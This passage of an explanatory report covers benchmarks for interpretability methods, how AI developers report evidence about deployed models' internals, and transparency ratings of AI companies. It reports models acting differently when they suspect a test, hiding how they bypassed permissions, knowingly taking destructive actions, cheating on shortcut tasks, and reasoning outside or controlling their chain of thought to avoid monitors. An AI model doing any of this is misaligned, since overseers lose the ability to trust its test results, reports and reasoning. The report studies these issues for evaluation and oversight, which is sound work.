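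A looser test can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the test kept all of a component's outgoing connections rather than only those in the circuit. A percentage is therefore nearly meaningless without a description of how it was measured. Researchers who claim to have found particular connections should test those connections and publish the exact procedure.

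### Good explanations of untrained networks

Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, can produce similarly plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

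In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of the open Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. They then scored a language model's descriptions of the features, much as SAEBench does. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped.

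The descriptions may have been correct, since features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which are easy to describe. But a random network has learned nothing, so a high score alone can't show that a method has found something the model learned.

Tests that intervene on the model can fail in a similar way. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of their autoencoders at random values and trained only the rest. On RAVEL's test of whether an intervention can change one fact about a city without changing others, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

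Researchers can detect misleading scores by running the method on a randomised control and reporting both scores, which takes little enough effort to be routine. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used untrained autoencoders and random activations as controls. One measure fell almost to zero on both, as it should, while another barely changed. Repeating the training provides a further check. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features from a random GPT-2 also received high scores for their descriptions, but different features appeared each time the researchers trained the autoencoder from a new random start.

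### Several circuits that fit equally well

A network can contain many circuits that each perform the same task perfectly, though researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task as if there could be only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit as a set of logic gates. That makes about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

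The problem also appears in language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and must write D. They varied only how common the words were. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits extracted from equally common words shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections.

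In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the word groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Someone who extracted one circuit for common words and another for rare ones could easily have missed this and concluded that the model handles them differently. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

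A circuit that changes from run to run may still work, but its exact connections deserve little weight. Researchers can extract it several times, keep the connections that recur, and test each version on the inputs used to find the others. Scoring a method by how closely its circuit matches one found by hand is risky, because the method may lose points for finding a different circuit that works just as well.

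### Small models standing in for large ones

Heap and colleagues also show why checking a measure on a small model isn't enough. In the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones, so the measure seemed to work. But the gap narrowed as the models grew, and the measure fails on the largest one.

The same caution applies to the misranking study, which used GPT-2 small for three of its four language tasks and a model with only four layers for the fourth. Its error rates could be higher or lower in current commercial models. Testing models of several sizes shows whether a result strengthens or weakens as models grow, but extending the trend to a model hundreds of times larger is still a guess.

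### Tasks with no room left

The misranking study also used ten tasks from InterpBench, whose small networks have known circuits. On seven of them, circuits found by attribution patching with integrated gradients matched the full model's answers 100% of the time, on average, so a better method could not have scored higher.

Such tasks also make a scoring rule look more reliable than it is. For this method, faithfulness misranked only 2.5% of pairs on InterpBench, compared with 24.4% on the language tasks. This must be partly because two circuits with perfect behaviour are tied, and Geng and colleagues never count a tie as an error.

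When scores are close, random variation can determine which design ranks first. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin's audit of SAEBench, compared four similar autoencoder designs, training each from three random starts. On several measures, a different design scored highest for each start. Two measures could also fall as training went on, which would make an untrained autoencoder look better than a trained one.

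Chanin calculated how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be reliable. At one setting of a SAEBench measure, the average score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, so almost any comparison from a single run would be unreliable. Benchmark organisers could print this threshold next to every leaderboard and retire tasks on which the leading methods differ by less than that.

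### Methods tuned to the benchmark

Tuning a method to a benchmark is harder to detect, because teams seldom publish the versions they discarded. Sometimes the tuning is open and legitimate, as with the winning method on RAVEL, but a method tuned this way may do worse on a different test.

Testing interpretability methods on planted behaviours is risky because a method can become good at spotting how researchers planted them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that results on models with planted behaviours depend strongly on how the models were trained. One of its experiments used sparse autoencoders on versions of a small Google model trained to show behaviours involving Italian food and military submarines. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviours, relevant features stood out from the noise. They also stood out in the original model, which had no planted behaviour, so an auditor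 who did not check that model could have wrongly reported the features as evidence of planting.

A fair test would include the original model and some behaviours planted by a method the tool's developers had never seen. Such tests will matter more as AI systems take over the work of improving interpretability tools. Barez and colleagues warn that automated feedback loops may maximise a measure without really improving understanding.

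### Mechanism or usefulness

Researchers also disagree about what a score should measure. Those whom Barez and colleagues call "ambitious" want a complete account of what a model computes. "Pragmatic" researchers would judge a method by whether it helps with a practical job, such as finding a hidden behaviour or preventing a harmful answer.

The XOR network strongly supports the pragmatic view. If thousands of incompatible explanations pass every test, a benchmark can't identify the true mechanism among them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. They cite a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics showed that swapping activations can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, and defenders replied that the resulting explanation was still useful for both purposes.

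Practical tests also compare interpretability tools with simpler ones. Barez and colleagues note that well-chosen prompts often control a model's behaviour better than methods that alter its internals, a difference that a faithfulness score does not measure.

The best argument for scoring mechanisms is that a practical test covers only the situations somebody thought to include, and people look inside models largely to learn about the situations such tests leave out. Without knowing why a tool finds planted behaviours, nobody can be confident that it will find behaviours that arose by accident or that a model is hiding.

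For now, usefulness seems the better basis for most scores, because researchers can measure it on large models and compare the results with those of methods that need fewer resources. But a high usefulness score does not justify claiming that a model contains nothing dangerous. That would require a complete account of the model's mechanism, which nobody can yet verify for a model of commercial size.

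The field has no widely accepted standard for either kind of score. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues found that researchers use incompatible measures, often show hand-picked examples and frequently omit simple baselines. They propose reporting five things for every method:

- how accurately it attributes behaviour to parts of the model
- how much of the behaviour it explains
- how stable its findings are
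- whether the parts it identifies cause the behaviour
- whether people can use the explanation

They concede that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that testing all five is expensive.

### Reading a reported score

1. Which model did the researchers test, and how does it compare in size and age with the one the claim is about?
2. What did they put in place of the activations they removed, and does the ranking hold under another rule?
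3. What did a random circuit, an untrained network or a simple prompt score?
4. How much does the result change when they run the method again?
5. Is the lead larger than that variation, and could a better method have scored higher?
6. Did the method's developers choose the test or see its answers?
7. For a planted behaviour, did the tool also raise an alarm on the original model?
8. Does the score measure a match with the model's computation or success at a practical job, and does the claim go further than that?

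## Reporting evidence about a deployed model's internals

A model may behave well in 2,000 test conversations because it is generally well behaved or because it detected that it was being tested. Its answers look the same either way, so some developers examine the model's activations before release and report their findings in the system card.

### Which system cards include it

Anthropic regularly reports evidence about its deployed models' internals. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, has a long section of white-box analyses. The section covers individual incidents, such as one in which the model hid how it had got around its permissions, and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it), including cases where the model doesn't mention this in writing. *Section 4b*, an online summary of that section, describes an automated pipeline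 that sampled transcripts from the model's training and used autoencoder features linked to deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model).

| Developer and model | Date in 2026 | What the developer examined | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Representations of being in a test, which it then weakened | The model may help with misuse more often in real use than in tests |
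| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Autoencoder features, emotion probes and representations of being in a test | The model sometimes suspected a test without writing so |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Activations during reckless or destructive actions | The model was aware that the actions were transgressive |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | June | Representations of tests and of real use | The model can largely tell them apart, with modest effects on behaviour so far |
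| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Actions and written reasoning, in its alignment tests | The model is better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Readouts of internal states, scored by a language model | Awareness of a test often influenced what the model did |

The claim about Mythos 5 shows what activations can add to a transcript. If a model deletes a customer's files to finish a job, a reader of the transcript can't tell whether it misunderstood its permissions or recognised that it was exceeding them. The difference matters because a misunderstanding calls for clearer instructions, while a knowing violation calls for different training. But finding the concept of wrongdoing in the activations doesn't prove that it influenced the action, since the same feature might be active when a model reads about wrongdoing.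 Barez and colleagues caution more generally against concluding too much from the presence of information in a network.

OpenAI also uses activations, but as a safeguard. Since GPT-5.6, it has used classifiers that read activations to detect cyber abuse. Such a classifier is much easier to check than a claim about what a model is aware of, because OpenAI can count missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests without explaining how the model works. The GPT-6 Astra card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives to written reasoning that OpenAI is still investigating.

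The Free Systems index also lists recent cards for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It is unclear whether any of these four cards reports comparable evidence. Google DeepMind, at least, has the expertise to produce it, since its researchers built Tracr.

### How Anthropic studied evaluation awareness

Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaved well in audits partly because it recognised them. The company looked for the model's internal representations of being in a test, weakened them and ran the audit again.

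Researchers often find such a representation by comparing activations on prompts that resemble tests with activations on prompts that resemble real use. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is an activation, they can remove the representation with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Suppose *h* is (10, 5) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The product *h* · *v* is 6 + 4 = 10, so the new activation is (10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3). Its product with *v* is zero, so the activation no longer carries information about the concept in that direction. Researchers can also find directions using autoencoder features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the Mythos Preview card, describes an autoencoder that Anthropic trained on activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "avoiding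 suspicion" and "security bypass", and the researchers used gradients to find the ones that affected the output.

Weakening the representations in Opus 4.6 led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model cooperated more with harmful instructions from the businesses deploying it and with attempts at misuse, while other results hardly changed. Anthropic concluded that the model might help with misuse more readily in deployment than its tests suggested.

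The company also offered a less worrying explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would also wonder this when a real criminal made the request. Mowshowitz says this shouldn't be very hard to check. One way would be to measure the representation during real misuse attempts that Anthropic has already caught. If it is as active then as it was in the audit, the less worrying explanation becomes more likely. He also reports that the intervention reduced what the model wrote about tests more than it reduced its unwritten awareness, so removing the awareness completely might have had a larger effect.

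An experiment like this needs a control, because a large enough change to any activation can make a model behave oddly. The standard control is to change the activations by the same amount in random directions and see whether behaviour worsens just as much. Readers also need the actual rates, since a company could reasonably describe a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 25% as modest.

Later cards report how often awareness occurs. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect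 of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% is not part of this trend because it measures only whether the model considered that it might be in a test.

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in direction or in size. That is a serious gap. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. If it treats the test as a game in which nothing matters, the audit makes it look worse.

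An outsider soon supplied part of the answer without seeing any activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line to the prompt to tell the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The size of the drop may not be typical, because peralice used only one task and chose the added line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. Telling a model about a test also differs from letting it form its own suspicion. Still, the experiment took a couple of days and shows the direction of the effect, at least for this task.

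| Step | Can an outsider repeat it on Claude? |
|---|---|
| Hold test conversations and grade them | Yes, given the scenarios and grading instructions |
| Add or remove hints that the conversation is a test | Yes |
| Find the representation of being in a test | No, because this requires the activations |
| Weaken it, or a random direction as a control | No, for the same reason |
| Run the whole experiment on an open-weight model | Yes, but the result describes that model |

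### The missing link to benchmarks

There is no clear example of a system card that cites a published benchmark score for the interpretability method it relies on. Such a score might appear in an appendix, since these cards can exceed 150 pages, but it would not be very informative, because MIB and AuditBench use open models with at most 70 billion parameters and nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run the same tests on Claude or GPT.

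Sharing the tool wouldn't solve this either, because an autoencoder trained on Mythos Preview's activations works only on that model or a close relative. A benchmark could score a second autoencoder that Anthropic built for Llama using the same method. A bad score would be a useful warning, but a good one wouldn't show whether the method also works on a much more capable model. Also, neither MIB nor AuditBench measures how well a tool detects evaluation awareness.

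This matters for figures like the 43%. The true share of transcripts depends on how often the tool detects real cases (its detection rate) and how often it flags transcripts where there is nothing to find (its false-alarm rate):

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

As a hypothetical example, if the tool detected 80% of true cases and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, a reported 43% would mean a true share of about 38%. If it detected 60% and wrongly flagged 10%, the true share would be 66%. Even the rise from 32% to 43% is reliable only if the tool worked equally well on both models.

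Anthropic could estimate both rates itself by training some copies of a model to behave differently when they suspect a test and others to behave the same even when they suspect one, then checking which copies the tool flags. The share of the second group that the tool flags would be the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's researchers already did something similar when they planted sabotage in three models to check their audit procedure.

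Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It also argues, based partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment, that severe, widespread hidden misalignment is unlikely. That argument is weaker if the model behaves better in the assessment because it recognizes that it is being tested.

### Written reasoning as a second window

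Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as the chain of thought, is easier to use as evidence than activations because anyone with access to it can read it. It is also weaker evidence, since a model can leave out considerations that affected its answer.

The GPT-6 Astra card describes a test in which OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions to see whether a monitor could detect its influence. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, and the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed evidence in the answers.

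OpenAI also measured how well models can control their chain of thought on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. It had evidently worked out or recalled the answer outside its chain of thought.

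These failures have limits. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the steps of a hard problem inside unrelated text, so a task that requires written reasoning should still leave evidence. In a test that told the model to sabotage OpenAI's systems while doing ordinary coding, a sensitive monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions caught nearly all successful sabotage, while a monitor with access to only the reasoning missed much more. But Astra can now do many more tasks without written reasoning, and it produces empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

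The problem extends beyond Astra. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows, and that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a November study from OpenAI, found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If so, developers may not be able to restore visible reasoning just by adjusting later training. The Astra card complicates this a little, because the model's control over its reasoning also increased during later training, and OpenAI had not established why.

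Interpretability is therefore becoming more necessary before anyone has shown that it is accurate enough. Comparing its results with the model's written reasoning would help. If a white-box tool detects awareness of a test in 43% of transcripts and the written reasoning mentions it in 10%, the model may be recognizing tests without writing that down, or the tool may be producing false positives. Readers can judge which is more likely if the company publishes both figures and the tool's error rates.

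### What companies release for others to check

Companies have released several interpretability tools, mostly for small open models. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Because Google had released the autoencoders, MIB could test some of them, and it found that their features located known variables no better than plain neurons did.

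Anthropic released circuit-tracing software for open models in 2025. It replaces parts of a model with components that are easier to interpret, then draws a graph of the features that led to a particular answer. A researcher can change one of those features and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. People can also use a version on the website Neuronpedia.

Several teams have used AuditBench's 56 test models to try new ways of finding hidden behaviour, and have published failures as well as gains. Barez and colleagues released code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods in their survey, which makes it easier for people without a company's resources to enter the field.

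All this lets outsiders test methods, but not claims about Claude or GPT. Companies are unlikely to publish the weights of their best models for that purpose, though they could publish more of the supporting material, such as a sample of transcripts with the tool's readouts and the instructions given to the judge model. For the steps that need activations, a company could let an outside evaluator choose the test conversations and the random directions, and watch its staff run the experiment. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for a different assessment, so this kind of access is feasible.

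### What a sound claim should state

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. For a system card, falsifiability means naming in advance a result that would change the company's decision. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that he could not tell how high Anthropic's rising biological test scores would have to go to trigger stricter rules. The same complaint applies to a rise in evaluation awareness from 32% to 43%.

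The claim also needs to identify the version of the model, since further training can change its representations, and to give the tool's error rates, the effect of the intervention and the result of the control. With invented figures, a sound statement could fit in one paragraph:

> We tested the released version of the model. Our detector flagged 85% of 500 conversations in which we had told the model it was in a test, and 6% of 500 ordinary conversations. When we weakened the representation the detector reads, cooperation with harmful requests rose from 2% to 5% of 1,000 conversations. None of twenty random changes of the same size raised it above 2.6%. An outside evaluator chose the random directions and checked the results. We would have delayed the release if cooperation had reached 8%. We have not tested whether the representation is also active during real misuse, and the model may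 have other ways of recognising a test that our detector misses.

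## Scoring companies on what they disclose

A statement like that would earn a company few or no points in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the main rating of AI transparency. Its 100 questions cover more basic facts, such as where the training data came from and how many people use the model. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published the index three times, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared, so the latest scores are a year old and cover models that their developers have since replaced, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

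### How a company earns a point

Each question, called an indicator, is worth one point, with no partial credit. Thirty-four indicators concern upstream resources, meaning the data, computing power and labour that went into the model. Thirty concern the model itself, including its test results, risks and release. The other 36 concern what happens downstream, such as usage, rules for users and monitoring after release. Every indicator has a definition, notes on what counts as an answer and, since 2025, a sample answer.

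Indicator 21 is the amount of computation in the model's final training run. To earn the point, a company must give a number to at least one significant figure and explain how it measured it. IBM's answer appears in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, published by the research centre that runs the index. IBM multiplied the processor time it had used by the number of arithmetic operations a processor performed in an hour:

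832,102 hours × 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per hour ≈ 5.66 × 10²³ operations

A reader can check IBM's figure for training compute using the common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token of training text. IBM reports 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 5.76 × 10²³ operations, within 2% of the figure IBM disclosed. IBM received the point for this question. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the answer to the same question as "Not disclosed", which scored zero.

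Some points are easier to earn. IBM's figure describes Granite 3.0 8B, although the model under assessment was Granite 3.3. When asked how it pays its suppliers of licensed data, IBM replied that its contract with one of them forbids disclosure, which also earns a point under the rules. It earned three more points on the people who create training data by stating that it had acquired no new data of this kind. A company that employs such workers would have to disclose its instructions to them and their pay, locations and protections to earn the same points.

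### Submitting and contesting a score

In 2023 the index team searched for public information itself. Since 2024 it has asked companies to write their own reports. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit one in 2025, down from 74%. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The team compiled reports on six other companies from public sources.

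Two team members scored each answer separately. Wan and colleagues report that the scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers and settled the rest by discussion. Companies then had a week to respond, and many emailed or met with the team. Their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points in this phase, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company's score therefore depends partly on how hard it argues its case, but the team publishes every answer with the reason for its mark, so anyone can inspect the result.

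That openness also helps readers judge possible conflicts of interest. The Stanford institutes that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of its lead researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

### The scores

The average was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
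|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | – | Index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | – | Index team |
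| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 | – | Index team |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | – | Index team |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change of method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports an increase from 37 to 58 over six months, during which the team began asking companies to answer directly. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators through that process. Some of this was real progress, since the information became public, but it doesn't show that companies had become more open without prompting.

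### Why the average fell by 17 points

The set of companies, the questions and what the companies were willing to publish all changed between 2024 and 2025. The published scores allow a fairly good estimate of the effect of the change in companies.

| Group | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 | – |
| The nine of them that the team scored again, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.7 |
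| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The change in which companies were scored accounts for about 11 points of the 17-point drop. The five companies that dropped out had scored above average, and the four newcomers averaged only 21.5. Those 11 points don't reflect the change in companies alone, because the newcomers also faced the new questions and none of them wrote its own report.

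The other 6.1 points are a net figure, because IBM and Writer gained 47 points between them while the other seven companies lost 102. Harder questions and real withdrawal of information both contributed to the losses, but their effects can't be separated using the published scores. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while the team adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. The unchanged indicators can explain at most nine points of any company's fall, so at least 20 of Meta's 29 lost points came from new or adapted indicators. Scoring the 2025 answers against the 2024 questions would largely separate the two effects.

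Many of the rewritten questions are stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities only as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A few questions became easier, since companies now need to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them.

Some of the withdrawal is well documented. In 2024 AI21 published its training computation (6 × 10²³ operations), energy use, carbon emissions and amount of training data, but in 2025 it published none of them. These omissions could account for up to four of the nine points it lost. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it used, but no longer disclosed how many.

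Mistral's 37-point fall, the largest, is harder to interpret because the team scored a model with downloadable weights in 2024 and Medium 3, whose weights are secret, in 2025. Mistral also stopped writing its own report, as did Anthropic, and these two companies account for 42 of the 55 points that the nine lost overall. Among the seven that wrote their own reports in both years, five scored lower, but the average fell by less than two points, from about 56 to about 54. The evidence supports the claim that several leading companies now publish less than they did, but a 17-point fall greatly overstates the change at a typical company.

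### What companies hide

Companies earned 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. They earned 25% for disclosing how, and how much, people use their models and 26% for computing power, but 69% for their rules on acceptable use. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their model's capabilities, but only four both tested its risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue its developer.

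Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build. IBM reported that Granite 3 8B cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and only $2 million for the final pretraining run. An outsider would struggle to work out this breakdown.

Companies also give different kinds of reasons for not disclosing information. Anthropic repeated the same statement for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, which are more useful because readers can dispute them. For example, it said that details of training data could help someone poison the data.

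### Why sellers to businesses score higher

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 and Amazon) averaged 68 points, and the other nine averaged 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask about training data and safeguards because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. Individuals choosing a chatbot have little use for such details.

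Effort is another possible explanation. All four of these companies wrote their own reports, but only three of the other nine did. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, while those that left the work to the team averaged 25. Among the seven that wrote reports, business sellers led the rest by 32 points, compared with 39 among all the companies, so effort seems to explain a modest part of the gap.

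The difference in effort may itself reflect openness. The companies that wrote reports still averaged somewhat higher, 4.6 points compared with 3.5, on six indicators that anyone can check from public material, such as whether the weights are available. It also matters that IBM, Writer and AI21 are not competing to build the most capable model. Amazon, the only business seller in the Frontier Model Forum, scored 39, close to Google's 41.

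### The Frontier Model Forum in the middle

The index covers all six Forum members except Microsoft. The five finished between fourth and ninth place, with scores from 31 to 46. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

This middle position may have more to do with how the team gathered the information. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the four Forum members among them took the bottom four places. The team compiled the reports for the other six, and Anthropic, the fifth member, came first in that group. The members end up in the middle of the full table partly because it mixes the two groups.

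None of the five Forum members disclosed how much computation they used for training, although the Forum has published guidance on measuring it, which the index's sample answer cites. Google replied that it endorsed the method and that an exact number might help competitors work out its approach.

### A rating that disagrees

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge companies' safety practices more directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June, including public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute published only the averages of their grades.

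Eight companies appear in both ratings:

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | Safety index: information sharing | Safety index: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ | C+ |
| Google | 41 | B− | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | B− | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D− | F |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D | D− |
| Mistral | 18 | D− | F |
| xAI | 14 | D | F |

The ratings disagree most about DeepSeek and xAI. The transparency index places DeepSeek just behind OpenAI, but the Future of Life Institute grades it well below OpenAI even for information sharing, and below xAI too. The ratings' different dates explain only part of the disagreement. In December 2025, xAI tied for last place in the transparency index, while the institute's winter edition ranked it fourth. It had fallen to seventh by July.

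Much of the disagreement comes from what each rating counts. DeepSeek earned points for publishing its model's weights and architecture and details of its training hardware. On the ten indicators about risks and the safeguards trained into the model, it earned two points, whereas OpenAI earned seven. The safety index focuses far more on these matters, including whether a company has a safety framework, which xAI has published and DeepSeek has not. The reviewers also marked leading companies down for weakening earlier promises to pause development, which would hardly affect a count of disclosures.

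With equal weighting, a company could stop publishing its risk tests, start publishing its water use and keep the same transparency score. Expert grading avoids this problem, but a reader who doubts DeepSeek's D− can't see how any individual reviewer reached it.

### Disclosure and safety

The transparency index rewards disclosure rather than safety. IBM earned its point for risk testing by reporting scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on seven kinds of harm, where higher is better, but it would have earned the same point by reporting scores of 0.3. The total is also not a good guide to which company discloses most about safety. Writer scored 72 overall and OpenAI 35, but Writer earned only four of the ten points for risks and safeguards, while OpenAI earned seven.

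One way to test the objection is to check whether companies that disclose more also do better on safety. The eight companies rank in a fairly similar order on disclosure and safety, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the safety reviewers also relied on what companies publish or choose to reveal in a survey. A secretive company would do badly in both ratings however careful it was in private. The safety grades also don't certify how safely individual models perform in production, as eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes.

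A company's score can't predict how a particular model will behave. Two Google models, for instance, had very different cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. A customer choosing between them needs the results for each model. The transparency index helps with that choice mainly by recording whether a developer publishes such results.

The index can also prompt companies to disclose more. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made safety promises to the White House had published nothing on how they protect model weights from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures, some of them because the index team had asked.

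Companies can learn to score well, though. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes transparency as a guiding principle from the start, but IBM scored only 64 in May 2024 and reached 95 about a year and a half later. Wan and colleagues observe that almost every IBM answer in 2025 follows the format of the sample answer. This is mostly harmless, since a standard format makes answers easier to compare, but it means some of the gain may come from knowing the marking scheme.

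A more serious limitation is that the scorers judge whether an answer is specific and complete but have no separate step for checking whether it is true. Arithmetic can expose a badly wrong figure for training computation, but it can't show whether a company's whistleblower policy protects anyone or whether staff followed the published release process.

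## Checking companies against their promises and the law

A scorer can confirm that a company has published a release process, but finding out whether its staff followed the process takes different work. The test is much the same whether the company made the promise voluntarily or under a law:

1. Find the exact wording of the promise, its date and the models it covers.
2. Turn it into acts that somebody could observe.
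3. Look for public evidence of each act.
4. Record whether the evidence shows that the company did it, shows that it didn't, or leaves the question open.

The last step is the hardest because a lack of evidence means different things for different promises. If a company promised to publish its model's limitations and published nothing, it has broken its promise. But a company that promised to guard against insiders stealing its model may have an excellent programme that it prefers not to describe, so the fair entry is "not shown" rather than "not done".

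### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators, which they based on the White House's own wording of the commitments. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 75.6% of them. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the promises.

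OpenAI did best, with 25 points (83%), and Apple did worst, with four (13%). The average was 53%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had more than 15 months to publish something.

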